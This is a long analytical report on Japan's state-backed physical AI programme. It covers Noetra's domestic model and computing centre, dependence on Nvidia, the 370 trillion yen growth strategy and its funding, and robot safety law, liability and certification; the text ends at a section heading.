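The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, so Noetra's run would be about 50 times as large. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, a short piece of text or other data. With 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, Noetra could train a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. Hamamoto mentions press reports of a target of about 1 trillion parameters. By the same rule, training a model of that size would take only 11 days.

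In practice Noetra will need much more time, because developers use a lot of computing power on experiments, failed runs and synthetic data, and often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. But after mid-2028, Noetra is more likely to run short of good factory data than of computing power. It still couldn't realistically compete with OpenAI on size, and METI hasn't asked it to.

### Nearly two years on rented computers

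Until June 2028, Noetra will train on computers that other providers run in Japan. The companies have not named the providers, but SoftBank is an obvious candidate. In December 2025, SoftBank started running a system of Nvidia GB200 processors, partly to develop its Sarashina models (SoftBank, 2025). It planned to open a cloud service for AI computing in October 2026, with its own operating software (SoftBank, 2026). It also wants to start a 50-megawatt data centre at Tomakomai, in Hokkaido, by March 2027.

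Rented computers should be enough for the first model, which deals mainly with language. If Noetra rented the equivalent of all of ABCI 3.0 for 90 days, it could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, more than the estimate for GPT-4. The omni-modal model will strain the rented capacity more, because a few seconds of video can contain as many tokens as several pages of text.

AI develops quickly, so a training plan that looks sensible in 2026 may be out of date when the centre opens almost two years later. OpenAI, for example, went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in about 15 months. The hardware will also have aged. Nvidia planned to start production shipments of the Rubin system in autumn 2026, so some customers will have had it for more than a year and a half by June 2028. Nvidia's published roadmap has a successor, Feynman, in 2028. Neither Nvidia nor Noetra has said whether Noetra could switch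 its order to newer processors.

The delay may do less harm than these dates suggest. Noetra is still hiring engineers and has yet to agree with its investors on sharing data, so if it already had 27,500 GPUs, many would probably be idle. Shinya Kato of IDC also notes that testing physical AI takes a long time, especially where lives are at stake. A maker of care robots can't replace its robots' model every three months and repeat all the safety tests each time. It may accept a slightly older model if the model is reliable and the developer promises to support it for years.

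### What Japan would control

Japan would control some parts of the system much more fully than others. The table assumes the centre is already running when a foreign supplier or government cuts off access.

| Layer | Who controls it | What happens after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia and its suppliers | Installed chips keep working, but Noetra can't replace or add to them |
| Software | Mostly Nvidia | Installed versions keep working, without new features or security fixes |
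| Base models | Noetra for its own, foreign developers for many others | Downloaded models keep working, but new versions may not arrive |
| Data | Japanese companies, if they keep it on computers they control | Little changes |
| Weights | Noetra, and the Japanese companies that receive copies | Companies can go on using and adapting them |
| Operation | Noetra and its contractors | Work continues if staff in Japan can run the centre alone |
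| Law | Japan for the centre, the United States for exports of American technology | American rules could block parts, software updates and repairs |

A chip cut-off would be much worse before June 2028, because Noetra would have a building with no computer in it. A cut-off after delivery would make the centre decline slowly. If 5% of the GPUs failed each year, Noetra would lose almost 1,400 in the first year and would need a stock of spares. An American ban on sales to Japan, a close ally, seems unlikely. Late deliveries are a more ordinary risk, since Nvidia has much bigger customers and most of its advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan. Japan is also funding its own chip industry, but that industry will not supply this centre.

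Software would be harder to replace than its place in the table suggests. Engineers write training programs around Nvidia's libraries, so moving a large project to another company's chips means rewriting parts of the code and tuning it again for speed. SoftBank's operating software can share out work between GPUs and customers, but it doesn't replace the Nvidia software underneath.

Noetra will train its base model from scratch, which is unusual in Japan. METI's agency NEDO published a summary of Noetra's bid that describes specialised Japanese models as dependent on foreign ones. The day before the computing centre was announced, Nvidia (2026) said that Stockmark, the Institute of Science Tokyo and SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions were adopting Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models, to build AI for Japanese users. Other developers rely on Chinese models. For example, the security company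 Asilla uses Qwen in a project that NEDO supports. Noetra's model could replace foreign models in such projects if it succeeds and developers choose to switch.

Japan's position is strongest on weights and data. Engineers can copy the weights, store them in several places and convert them for other processors. Workplace data is also safe from a foreign cut-off, although companies could lose control of it by uploading it to a foreign cloud service. American law can require American cloud companies to hand over data even when they store it abroad, so Noetra has good reason to use its own centre or Japanese providers for confidential factory records.

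It is harder to judge how much the centre's operation will depend on foreign companies, because the contractors are not yet public. *SoftBank leads Japan's sovereign AI push, with Foxconn eyeing the compute backbone* (Tu, 2026) described the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn as a likely infrastructure partner. Foxconn controls Sharp, one of Noetra's investors. A foreign contractor could build the centre without controlling the models, provided that Noetra's own staff learn to run and repair the centre.

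### Robot makers and Nvidia's open models

Noetra will also compete with models from its own supplier, Nvidia. In the week of the announcement, Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries committed to build on Nvidia's Cosmos, a family of world models, and Isaac GR00T, a robot foundation model meant mainly for humanoids. IDC lists the uses as industrial automation, elder care, surgical assistance and retail.

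Nvidia presents the two efforts as complementary and says Japanese developers will get Noetra's weights alongside Nvidia's own models. A robot maker could combine them, for example by using Noetra's model to understand a foreman's instructions in Japanese, Cosmos to produce training videos and GR00T to control the robot's arms. But the two efforts also overlap heavily. Noetra's first model will do much the same work as Nemotron, its last is supposed to be a world model like Cosmos, and AIRoA's robot model competes directly with GR00T.

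Nvidia's advantage is that its models are available now, while Noetra's world model isn't due until March 2031. IDC forecasts that in the meantime Japanese sales of commercial humanoids will more than triple, from 14.2 billion yen in 2027 to over 47 billion in 2030, and that the number sold will rise more than fivefold. A robot maker that has built its simulations and safety tests around Nvidia's Cosmos would need a good reason to change. Noetra could offer one if its model performed much better on Japanese factory data. Accepting the same data formats as Nvidia's would also help, because companies could then try the model without rebuilding their systems.

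Nvidia has less need to win this contest. It can afford to give models away because they help sell its processors, which both Noetra and its rivals use for training.

Robots also need processors on board. StorageReview says Nvidia's plans in Japan combine the national centre, models for particular industries and "specialized edge hardware", meaning computers inside or close to machines. If most of Japan's 10 million robots used Nvidia's on-board computers, the country would depend on the company for far more than one data centre. A Japanese alternative is more realistic for robots than for the data centre, because running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. Preferred Networks plans to launch its next AI processors in 2027 and then test them with Toyota in robots that have to react quickly, according to Asia Times.

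### South Korea and France buy the same chips

Other countries that want their own models also buy from Nvidia. Nvidia (2026) announced in July that the South Korean internet company NAVER plans to expand an Nvidia-based centre in Sejong from 55 to 200 megawatts by 2028, which would make it larger than Noetra's. NAVER is working with Nvidia and the investment firm Brookfield, and intends the centre to serve many customers. Paying customers could keep it busy even if NAVER's own models disappointed, whereas Noetra's centre depends much more on one state-backed project. Nvidia says that organisations across Japan will get access to Noetra's centre as it expands, but there are no published terms.

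France's leading AI developer, Mistral, has made a multibillion-dollar agreement with Microsoft that draws on thousands of Rubin GPUs, according to Nvidia. Mistral releases open models, and the partners want governments and regulated industries to be able to run them on computers they control. Like the Japanese developer, Mistral bases its case for sovereignty on models and data. But Mistral is an established company with products to sell, while Japan's Noetra had not yet released its first model by early December 2026.

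### Does dependence on Nvidia defeat the purpose?

The Next Web objects that Japan has handed the whole system to a single American supplier, a trade-off that Europe has spent two years debating. It describes Japan's version of sovereignty as owning the models and their deployment "while renting the silicon". IDC places the arrangement between full independence and outright subordination, and warns that using Nvidia's technology could deepen Japan's dependence over time.

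Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued the opposite at the July launch. According to GENIAC, he said that Japan "should not outsource its national intellectual capital" and should build and protect its own AI. He meant the knowledge in Japanese factories, and on this view it matters little who made the processors. Nvidia profits when countries accept this argument, but the argument is partly right, because Japanese companies would keep the model weights they already hold even after a cut-off.

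The argument is weaker over a longer period. If a cut-off came in 2030, Noetra would have to train its next models on an ageing computer while foreign developers moved to better machines. After a few years, the domestic model might be secure but no longer good enough for new robots.

Japan couldn't have avoided this risk by choosing another supplier. The companies that sell enough advanced processors for a centre of this size are American or Chinese, and Japan is trying to depend less on both countries. Splitting the order between Nvidia and its American competitor AMD would have protected Noetra from one company's prices and shortages, but not from American export controls. It would also have made the centre harder to run, because engineers would have had to support two kinds of software.

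Noetra could get some of that protection more cheaply by buying spare GPUs with the original order and regularly testing its training programs on a small number of processors from another company. Its engineers would then at least know how much work changing suppliers would take. Neither Noetra nor METI has announced such a precaution.

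## The $2.3 trillion growth strategy and the public money behind the plan

Japan's government expects companies and the state to invest more than 370 trillion yen, about $2.3 trillion, in 17 fields by fiscal 2040. Less than 3% of that sum, which reports on the robot plan often mention, is for physical AI. The government has not said how much of the total will be public money. The state's budget for the domestic AI model is far smaller and easier to trace.

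### From a list of products to a national total

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered the work on 4 November 2025, soon after taking office. According to the Cabinet Secretariat, she asked ministers to draw up "public-private investment roadmaps" with the content, timing and amount of investment in each field. She argues that Japan's technology and labour efficiency compare well with other countries', but that the country lacks domestic investment.

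By March 2026 officials had chosen 61 products and technologies, according to Digital Watch's *Japan expands strategic investment in AI, quantum computing, and drones*. On 10 March the growth strategy council discussed the first draft roadmaps, which covered 27 of them. The Cabinet Secretariat's text began with physical AI. Officials promised spending estimates by the summer.

The business newspaper Nikkei reported the $2.3 trillion total on 19 June, and Reuters relayed it in *Japan to target $2.3 trillion public-private investment by 2040* (2026). The government presented the figure on 24 June, so Agence France-Presse's date of May was about a month too early. By 24 June, officials had also added liquefied natural gas carriers, bringing the number of products to 62.

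The council approved the final strategy and roadmap on 21 July, with the same sums for individual products as in June. But the government raised a related goal, for annual private investment in the whole economy in fiscal 2040, from 200 trillion to 250 trillion yen. It was following the business lobby Keidanren, which had announced the higher figure at the council's meeting on 30 June.

### What the 370 trillion yen counts

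The Cabinet Office explains how it estimated public and private investment in *戦略17分野の「主要な製品・技術等」における官民投資額*, a table it presented in June. Officials first decided how Japan could win a market for each product and what support that would take. Assuming the support would come, they asked leading companies and industry bodies how much they planned or expected to invest, and added up the answers. Where there were too many companies to ask, or companies could not forecast far enough ahead, officials extrapolated from growth rates. They estimated government investment using "mechanical" assumptions that depend on how quickly a product is likely to move from research to trials, sales and mass production.

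The total of over 370 trillion yen covers 15 years, or about 25 trillion yen a year. It is separate from the 250 trillion yen goal, which is for private investment of every kind in a single year. The total is incomplete because the estimate for video games stops in fiscal 2033 and the one for data centres and batteries stops in fiscal 2035, which is one reason the government says "over" 370 trillion.

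Officials must have working figures for the public share of at least some products, but they have published only combined sums. Takaichi told the council in July that ministers would settle the state's part in the annual budgets, according to the minutes (内閣府, *令和８年第11回経済財政諮問会議・第７回日本成長戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2026). As a rough guide to the possible scale, a Cabinet Office simulation assumes 10 trillion yen a year of extra state spending, after inflation, or 140 trillion yen over the 14 budgets from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2040. Takaichi called this an example, not a ceiling. Some of the spending would go to other programmes, so it is not a share of the 370 trillion.

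It is also unclear how much of the investment is new. Spending on a factory that a chipmaker had decided to build before Takaichi took office would probably count, because officials collected companies' plans without separating out what the strategy had added. The simulation estimates that the strategy, if it works fully, would add about 410 trillion yen of private investment by fiscal 2040. That estimate is for the whole economy and depends on a rise in productivity that at least one council member doubted.

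### How much of it is for robots and their AI

The sums in circulation differ in size, period and origin.

| Sum | Trillion yen | Share of 370 trillion | Period | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 fields | Over 370 | 100% | To fiscal 2040 | Companies and the state |
| AI and chips together | 101.6 | 27% | To fiscal 2040 | Companies and the state |
| Chips | 68.0 | 18% | To fiscal 2040 | Companies and the state |
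| AI for particular fields, such as medicine or finance | 23.1 | 6% | To fiscal 2040 | Companies and the state |
| Physical AI, especially robots | 10.5 | 2.8% | To fiscal 2040 | Companies and the state |
| Domestic AI model, ceiling | 1.0 | 0.3% | Five years | The state |
| Domestic AI model, first year | 0.3873 | 0.1% | Fiscal 2026 | The state |

Headlines that link $2.3 trillion to the robots are misleading because they attribute the whole strategy's investment to a small part of it and make a forecast of mostly unspecified investment look like a budget. 李's *本土模型+千万机器人！日本祭出"主权AI"大计，2.3万亿美元押未来* puts the domestic model, ten million robots and a $2.3 trillion bet in one headline and calls the first two the core of the growth strategy. But the government expects more than twice as much investment in video games by fiscal 2033 as in physical AI by fiscal 2040. Dividing $2.3 trillion by 10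 million robots gives $230,000 per robot, while dividing the physical AI estimate gives about $6,500. The second figure is less than the price of most of today's humanoids, so the estimate either leaves out many of the purchases or assumes much cheaper machines.

Takaichi has used a broader figure. According to the minutes of the June meeting, she said the roadmaps would draw 78.5 trillion yen into physical AI and the chips at its core, which a government summary rounds up to 80 trillion. Chips make up 87% of that sum, and many of them will go into products other than robots. Some smaller items elsewhere in the strategy will also help robot makers, including 0.2 trillion yen for permanent magnets and 6.3 trillion for refining and recycling minerals, partly abroad. These could ease the shortage of rare earths for motors, which the robot strategy does not address.

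The government expects Japanese makers to sell 20 trillion yen of AI robots in 2040 alone, almost twice the 10.5 trillion yen that companies and the state will have invested in physical AI over the previous 15 years. For chips, it expects 68 trillion yen of investment to support annual sales of 40 trillion. Robots should need less investment for each yen of sales because chip factories are exceptionally expensive, but the robot estimate still leaves little room for products that fail.

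In July the Cabinet Office also estimated how far the effects would spread through the economy, in *戦略17分野における「主要な製品・技術等」の官民投資ロードマップ（案） 参考資料*. It put the effect of physical AI at 144.4 trillion yen by fiscal 2040, nearly 14 times the investment, compared with 6.5 times for chips. Its economists used tables of what each industry buys from the others to trace a robot order back to the makers of the robot's motors and steel, then added what workers and companies would spend from the extra income. This method counts a motor once when the motor maker sells it and again as part of the finished robot, so the result is not comparable with GDP. The estimate also starts from assumed robot sales, so it cannot show whether those sales will happen.

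### Where the 387.3 billion yen comes from

METI gives NEDO the model's fiscal 2026 budget as a grant, and NEDO commissions the work. The state normally pays the full cost of commissioned work, whereas GENIAC covers only part of developers' computing costs.

METI's planning slides contain two figures for the same budget. The budget page lists 387.3 billion yen, while a diagram of the project's inputs and goals lists 378,299 million yen, about 9 billion less. METI doesn't explain the difference, but it is probably a typing error. Swapping the 7 and the first 8 in the second figure gives 387,299 million, which rounds to 387.3 billion.

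The slides do not show which account the money comes from. METI justifies the project partly by its contribution to "green transformation", the government's programme for cutting emissions while the economy grows. That programme has its own funds and may be paying for some of the model, which would explain why a project about robots has a carbon dioxide target.

Funding for the model is in the initial budget for fiscal 2026, whereas GENIAC's latest money came from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025. Takaichi wants to fund all continuing programmes through initial budgets, because companies cannot plan around supplementary budgets, which parliament passes after the fiscal year has started.

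Noetra could hardly spend 387.3 billion yen on ordinary research by March 2027, since its contract is due only in late August and only about 100 engineers are planned. Much of the money will presumably pay for processors ordered in advance or stay with NEDO for later use. If the state eventually pays the full 1 trillion yen, 612.7 billion remains for the other four years, or about 153 billion a year. The project would have received almost two-fifths of that total before passing its first annual review.

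The amount for fiscal 2027 depends on the draft national budget, which the cabinet normally approves in late December. For growth projects, the government has lifted the usual limit on what ministries may request and lets them list a project without naming a sum, so this year's requests are a weaker guide than usual to what a project will get. If the model's fiscal 2027 budget were far below 150 billion yen, the project would probably not reach its funding ceiling unless later budgets made up the difference.

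### A special account and the central bank's shares

The projects that ministers can finance this way belong to a new part of the budget, the "strong and prosperous Japan" investment quota, which starts in fiscal 2027. Its budgets will usually follow multi-year plans, and the government says it will cut programmes that attract little private investment. The government also intends to relax a rule that limits payments into state-supported funds to three years at a time. A robot maker deciding whether to build a factory would then know more about what support to expect in the third or fourth year.

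The government is setting up a separate special account for the fields that matter most to economic security. On 6 November Takaichi said money for it would come from the Bank of Japan. The central bank spent more than a decade buying exchange-traded funds, which are bundles of shares, and many are now worth much more than it paid. It has decided to sell them faster, and the government will borrow against the extra gains by issuing "bridging bonds", so it can promise support now and repay the bonds as the gains arrive.

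This gives companies more certainty than a yearly grant. But the Bank of Japan already hands most of its profits to the treasury, so gains spent on chips or robots will not be available later for pensions or debt. The size of those gains also depends on share prices. Takaichi left the choice of projects for the account to the budget talks. The domestic AI model looks like a natural candidate, since its strongest justification is insurance against losing access to foreign models.

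### Chips and Rapidus

The government wants sales of chips made in Japan to reach 15 trillion yen by 2030 and 40 trillion by 2040, according to the growth strategy. Sales would have to grow by about 10% a year between those years. The chip target covers production in Japan regardless of who owns the factory, so chips from the Taiwanese company TSMC's factory in Kumamoto should count toward it. The robot target is for Japanese companies to hold 30% of the market, so a Chinese company's robots would not count toward it even if they were assembled in Japan.

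An AI robot needs a fast processor to run its AI model and several kinds of cheaper chips to read its sensors and control its motors. Japanese companies are stronger in the cheaper kinds. The government wants designers to start from what a robot or vehicle must do and work back to the chips, so that makers of machines, parts and chips develop their products together.

For the most advanced chips, Japan is relying heavily on Rapidus, a company that eight Japanese firms backed in 2022. It has built a factory in Chitose, on Hokkaido, and aims to begin mass production there in 2027 using technology developed with IBM. By spring 2025 METI had approved up to about 1.7 trillion yen for Rapidus, well above the funding ceiling for the AI model. SoftBank, NEC and Sony are shareholders in both Rapidus and Noetra.

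Rapidus needs customers, and the government hopes that physical AI will create demand in Japan for the kind of chip Rapidus makes. Robots alone could not provide enough. Even if all 10 million robots carried a Rapidus processor, those sales would be spread over more than a decade, while people worldwide buy more than a billion smartphones a year. Most orders would have to come from data centres and cars. Noetra's computing centre will not add to demand for Rapidus chips because it will use Nvidia processors.

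### The draft action plan of 8 December

On 8 December, the government presented a draft action plan to turn the July strategy into budgets and deadlines. It covers fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2031 and includes the 350,000 AI robots planned for 2030. In October, Takaichi asked ministers to include the investment they expect over those five years, the budget they need and the results they want. She later put a senior official in charge at each ministry. The final plan should therefore contain the first detailed figures for public and private investment, and the cabinet is due to adopt it by the end of the year.

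Jiji Press reported that the draft covers 55 products and technologies and makes 28 of them priorities, but did not explain why there are seven fewer than in July. A month earlier the government had proposed 16 priority items, including chips, physical AI and shipbuilding, according to 日本時事新聞's *成長戦略の実行計画案、重点16項目を提示 首相、日銀ETFの追加売却益を新特別会計の財源に* (2026). Some of those items may have combined several products. Even so, because more than half the entries are priorities, the list gives budget officials little help in choosing between them, and physical AI gains less from being on it.

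### Can Japan afford the strategy?

Japan's public debt is already more than twice the size of its economy, and its ageing population will need more spending on pensions and care. Ken Kobayashi, head of the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry, told the council in July that a weak yen or a rapid rise in interest rates would hurt companies and households. He supports the strategy but wants it to keep the confidence of financial markets. Tomoko Yoshino, head of the trade union confederation Rengo, pointed out that the Cabinet Office projects continuing deficits even with high growth. She asked the council to check deficits and interest payments regularly, as well as debt.

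The government aims to reduce debt steadily relative to GDP, which is possible even with a deficit. Suppose debt is 200% of GDP. If GDP grows by 3% a year before adjusting for inflation, which is roughly the government's goal, it can run a deficit of almost 6% of GDP without raising the ratio. With 1% growth, the limit is only about 2%. The policy therefore looks affordable if GDP grows as planned, but weak growth would make it dangerous because the debt from the extra spending will remain.

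In June, Miku Hirano, chief executive of the AI company Cinnamon, identified the weak point in the simulation in which debt falls. The simulation assumes that annual productivity growth will rise from 0.5% to more than 1%, although it has been about 0.5% for over 20 years. AI is supposed to provide most of the improvement. Yutaka Matsuo, the government's AI adviser, was more optimistic and said that recent AI agents could add even more than the simulation assumed. Rapid progress since then supports his view of what AI can do, but productivity will rise only once employers use it. Hirano expects software to have an effect within a few years and physical AI to take longer. If so, robots will do little for public finances before the extra borrowing begins to build up.

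Takaichi answered the general worry by citing her record. The fiscal 2026 national budget kept new borrowing below 30 trillion yen for the second year running. Masazumi Wakatabe, an economist on the council, argued that the new debt goal is stricter than the old aim of a single-year surplus before interest payments. Others thought the government was too cautious. Takuji Aida of Crédit Agricole said in June that Japan was short of about 30 trillion yen of investment a year, and that extra state spending could go well beyond 10 trillion yen.

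### Choosing the right industries

新家 (2026), in *【1分解説】戦略17分野の官民370兆円投資とは？*, warned that a field that looks promising today may not keep its advantage, because technology and foreign competitors move quickly. Noriko Endo, a Waseda University professor on the council, raised a related concern about who will be responsible for the plan, since many of the people now in charge will have changed jobs or retired by 2040. She wanted the government to spend its limited money first on the fields it considers most important.

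Toshihiro Nagahama, an economist who also advises the council, cited the state-backed Cool Japan Fund as a warning. The fund invests in selling Japanese culture abroad and stopped approving new projects in summer 2025 after poor results. He told the council that the US CHIPS Act ties payments to milestones such as factory investment and production, and that companies may have to return money if they miss them. In a later note for his research institute, 第一ライフ資産運用経済研究所, he again called for strict targets and repayment conditions. Noetra's yearly stage gates would let NEDO stop future payments but not recover money the company has already spent on processors.

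Takaichi accepts that people doubted officials' ability to pick industries in the past. She said in July that companies and academics had shaped the choices this time, with 186 participants in 54 working-group meetings. Their knowledge should help to avoid obvious mistakes, but companies that advise on which products deserve support have a stake in the answer, and the meetings could not include firms that have yet to be founded. She replies more convincingly that the government plans to judge the 17 fields as a portfolio, in which some investments fail, and to move money as conditions change. Hirano wanted the government to also decide in advance who may end a project and on what grounds. Without such rules, ministries usually find it easier to continue a disappointing project than to admit failure.

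### Will companies invest their own money?

Companies will have to provide most of the 370 trillion yen if the state is to avoid enormous borrowing. Endo told the council in June that the government cannot force private firms to invest in its chosen fields and should concentrate on rules that help new companies replace old ones. Sumiko Takeuchi, an energy specialist, feared that companies would invest but come to depend on state support. The two concerns are compatible, since a robot maker might build a factory while subsidies last and close it when they end because it never found enough customers willing to pay full price.

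The government hopes that commitments over several years will persuade companies to move first. Keidanren's higher goal suggests that business leaders like the approach, though it does not bind the lobby's members. At the November council meeting, companies working on physical AI called for faster development of the domestic AI base, and six days later others asked the prime minister for several years of help with deployment. The companies showed interest, but they were mainly asking the state to spend.

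Noetra will be an early test of whether public funding can attract the private investment on which the wider strategy depends. Neither the company nor METI has published a figure for private investment in the project. If the state provides 1 trillion yen and companies contribute little beyond seconded engineers, the model may still be useful, but the project will have attracted little private money.

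## Safety rules, liability and the July 2026 AI Basic Plan

Many of the robots in Japan's plan are meant to work beside nurses, shoppers and hotel guests, but several of the rules for them date from a time when robots operated behind fences. Ministries have promised to clarify these rules, mostly without a deadline. The second AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted on 14 July 2026, describes how the government wants to manage the risks of AI in general, but it places no direct duties on robot makers.

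### The 80-watt rule

The labour ministry added rules for industrial robots to its safety ordinance in 1983, as Kazuyuki Fujimori recounts in *産業用ロボットの特別規制について*. Under Article 150-4, if touching an industrial robot with a rated output above 80 watts could endanger workers, the employer must put up a fence or enclosure, or prevent the danger in some other way. The threshold is low for a machine that does physical work, since lifting a 20-kilogram box by one metre in one second takes almost 200 watts.

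An employer can sometimes use a robot without a fence. According to a leaflet from MHLW, the health and labour ministry, a December 2013 notice lets people work alongside a robot if a risk assessment finds that contact no longer puts them in danger. The employer must keep a record of the assessment. This works well for an arm that does one job at one bench. It is much harder for a robot that moves around a building and chooses its own movements, because the employer must consider every corridor and every object the robot might carry. A software update could then make the assessment out of date.

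In the implementation roadmap, the ministries name this rule as an obstacle in 15 of the 16 fields they examine in detail, all except defence. They promise to work out safety measures for each type of machine, based on the findings of a labour ministry panel on unmanned machines. The panel has met about once a month since 26 November 2025.

The panel published its interim report, *機械の無人運転における安全確保等に関する専門家検討会 中間とりまとめ*, on 29 June 2026. The report sorts machines into four groups by their surroundings and how they are controlled. It distinguishes places where people and machines mix from zones with controlled entry, and considers who should be responsible for safety measures. The government had asked for this analysis by the first half of 2026. Slides from the infrastructure ministry show that the measures themselves will follow only "as soon as a conclusion is reached".

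Care homes and shops may have to wait longest. The panel grew out of complaints from construction companies, which were reluctant to use unmanned machinery because the law doesn't specify how to make it safe enough. Its industry experts come from ports, civil engineering, forestry and farming. Their simplest solution, keeping people out of the area where the machine works, won't work in a care home.

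Leaving the rules unclear also carries risks, because robots could take over some tasks that now injure or kill workers. About 30 security guards die at work each year, mostly while directing traffic, according to METI's April summary, and forestry workers have accidents at roughly ten times the average rate.

### Fire, radio and road rules

The other legal obstacles are more technical, and only one comes with a date.

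| Law | Problem for robots | Promise | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire Service Act and local fire ordinances | Lithium-ion batteries could catch fire while several robots charge unattended | Study real cases in factories and warehouses, then clarify how fire standards apply | None |
| Building Standards Act | Fire walls and shutters stand in the way of robots that cross a warehouse | Write design guidelines and tests for equipment that crosses fire barriers | None |
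| Radio Act | Limits on signal strength reduce a robot's range on building sites | Clarify which radio systems robots may use and how | None |
| Road traffic and vehicle laws | Walking robots cannot mix with pedestrians, even in tests | Clarify the criteria for tests on pavements | End of 2026 |

Fire barriers show why these rules can't simply be dropped. When a detector senses smoke, a shutter comes down to stop the fire spreading, and a robot standing underneath would hold it open. The ministries want carrying machines to stay clear of that space and conveyors to be linked to the shutters. A robot could also receive the alarm and drive away, but its maker would have to show that this works even when the battery is flat or the radio signal fails.

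The cabinet's regulatory reform plan of 21 July, summarised in the Cabinet Office's *規制改革実施計画（令和８年７月21日閣議決定）概要（主な事項）* (2026), sets the date for walking robots. At present, testers have to rope off part of the pavement, according to a summary of the reform council's recommendations. The Cabinet Office's regional revitalisation secretariat links the change to requests from the cities of Sendai and Kitakyushu. The change would make tests more realistic but would not by itself allow everyday deliveries.

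The list of reforms also includes storage batteries and wireless charging, but not the 80-watt rule or self-charging robots. In the same plan, the cabinet promises to speed up reform by setting review deadlines in advance. The cabinet could usefully start with the rules in the table.

If the police classify a patrol robot used on public roads and squares as a "remotely operated small vehicle", a person has to operate it from a distance, which cancels much of the labour saving. Its maker may also need to certify it under a Japanese industrial standard and recertify it after every new version. The ministries want to avoid duplicate requirements, but they have not said how much human supervision they would accept.

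### If a robot injures a care-home resident

Suppose a wheeled robot with an arm is taking lunch to residents. It miscalculates the gap beside a woman with a walking frame and knocks her over, breaking her hip. The 80-watt rule doesn't protect her, because it covers danger to workers. A care worker with the same injury could claim workers' compensation without proving anyone was at fault.

Japan has no liability law specifically for AI or robots, so the woman would have to rely mainly on the Civil Code and the Product Liability Act of 1994. She could have claims against four parties.

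- **The care home** is the most obvious one to sue, because it has a contract with her and a duty to keep her reasonably safe. A court would probably ask whether the home had assessed the risk, trained its staff and let the robot into a crowded corridor at lunchtime.
- **The robot maker** is liable under the Product Liability Act if a defect in the robot caused the fall, even if the maker was not careless. A defect means that the robot lacked the safety people can normally expect. The maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at delivery. An importer counts as a maker, so she would not have to sue a factory in China.
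- **The model developer** is harder to reach. The Act covers physical goods, which include a robot with its built-in software but not a model that the robot maker downloads. She would normally have to prove that the developer was negligent, which is very difficult without its training and test records.
- **The system integrator** could be liable for negligence if it set the robot's speed too high or never tested it near walking frames. If it built the complete system from parts, a court might also treat it as a maker.

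The robot maker could try to recover its losses from the developer, but its success would depend on their contract or, for the domestic model, on Noetra's still unpublished licence. Japan has made no change comparable to the European Union's revised product liability directive, which addresses part of the problem by explicitly covering software, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026.

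She would struggle most to find out what went wrong. The cause could be the model, a dirty camera, a bad speed setting or a trolley that a worker left in the corridor, and the companies she is suing hold most of the evidence. For shipyards, the ministries plan a system that stores an AI robot's decisions and sensor readings for investigators to check after an accident. For care, they promise to clarify who is responsible, how to assess risks and how to manage safety, but they don't mention such records. The hotel industry is also waiting to learn whom a guest should contact when a robot damages a suitcase.

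Japan already has a better arrangement for cars. Whoever operates a car is liable for injuries unless they can prove, among other things, that they were not careless and the car was not defective. Insurance is compulsory, so victims usually get paid while the companies dispute the cause. The ministries have not proposed a similar scheme for robots. It would help residents and make care homes less wary of buying robots, but the premiums would be a burden for homes that can't raise their fees.

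### Safety certification and the security label

The ministries plan a certification scheme for AI robots, backed by an organisation that can carry out advanced tests. The AI Robotics Strategy mentions safety, security, privacy and cooperation with people as areas that technical standards should cover. The ministries may then make certification a condition for subsidies. They have not announced a testing body, a first set of requirements or a starting date.

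Linking certificates to subsidies is a quick way to raise standards because it needs no new ban. But companies that pay for their own robots could ignore the scheme, and they might buy the cheapest machines. Big retail chains, for example, often don't qualify for the existing subsidies, which go to small and medium-sized firms. To protect the public, certification will eventually have to cover unsubsidized robots too.

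Seven members of the government's regulatory reform council, including Takafumi Ochiai and Makiko Nakamuro, recommended more flexible rules in *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見*. They want regulators to specify the result a machine must achieve instead of its detailed design, to plan regulation, standards and certification together, and to tighten rules where the risk justifies it. For a carrying robot, a result-based rule might limit the force of a collision with a person and let the maker choose between soft padding, lower speed and better sensors.

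Such a rule would also work better for AI that is updated often. Each retrained model can behave differently from the one that passed the test. Full certification after every update would be impractical, but the certificate would be meaningless if updated models were never retested. A sensible compromise is to let developers update the model freely while a separate, simpler system enforces limits, such as a maximum speed near people. The ministries have not explained how they would treat updates.

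There is no agreement yet on what to test. In August 2026, a discussion group at a workshop on AI quality considered robots that do housework, cook or provide care. AIST published the group's report, *フィジカルAIの品質管理*, which notes that developers have no adequate list of hazards for these robots. For instance, a plate becomes a hazard if the robot breaks it and leaves sharp edges on the floor. Existing benchmarks also test one task at a time and can count a task as a success even if the robot did it dangerously. The group recommended first working out how much a robot can do safely, then building it to stay within those limits, but admitted that nobody may want a robot limited in this way.

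For security, the ministries are considering JC-STAR, possibly in an extended form. JC-STAR is a label for internet-connected devices that Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency has run since 2025. At the lowest level, makers declare that their own devices meet basic requirements, such as decent passwords and software updates. The higher levels involve outside testing, and a robot that can lift a person should need one of them. But the label was designed for cameras and routers, so even those levels would not show whether someone could trick the robot's AI into a dangerous movement, which is a good reason to extend it.

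### What the AI Safety Institute does

Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government set up in February 2024, develops methods for testing AI and works with similar institutes abroad. On 23 July 2026 its robotics group published *AI ロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド*, a guide to what developers and users should examine when assessing an AI robot's safety. The guide could become a basis for certification, but companies can ignore it because AISI is not a regulator and cannot order a robot off the market.

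The government plans to roughly double AISI's staff, using the British institute as a model, according to the Cabinet Office's July slides. Much of the new capacity may go to work other than robot safety, because the Basic Plan gives AISI a long list of tasks, including testing the most capable general models and their hacking abilities. The ministries also want help on robot safety from the Japan Robot Association and the industry forum that grew out of the 2015 strategy.

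Engineers have been drafting an international standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance and so cannot safely just switch off. Such a standard would matter more to Japanese exporters than a domestic certificate because foreign customers are more likely to recognise it.

### Video from homes and workplaces

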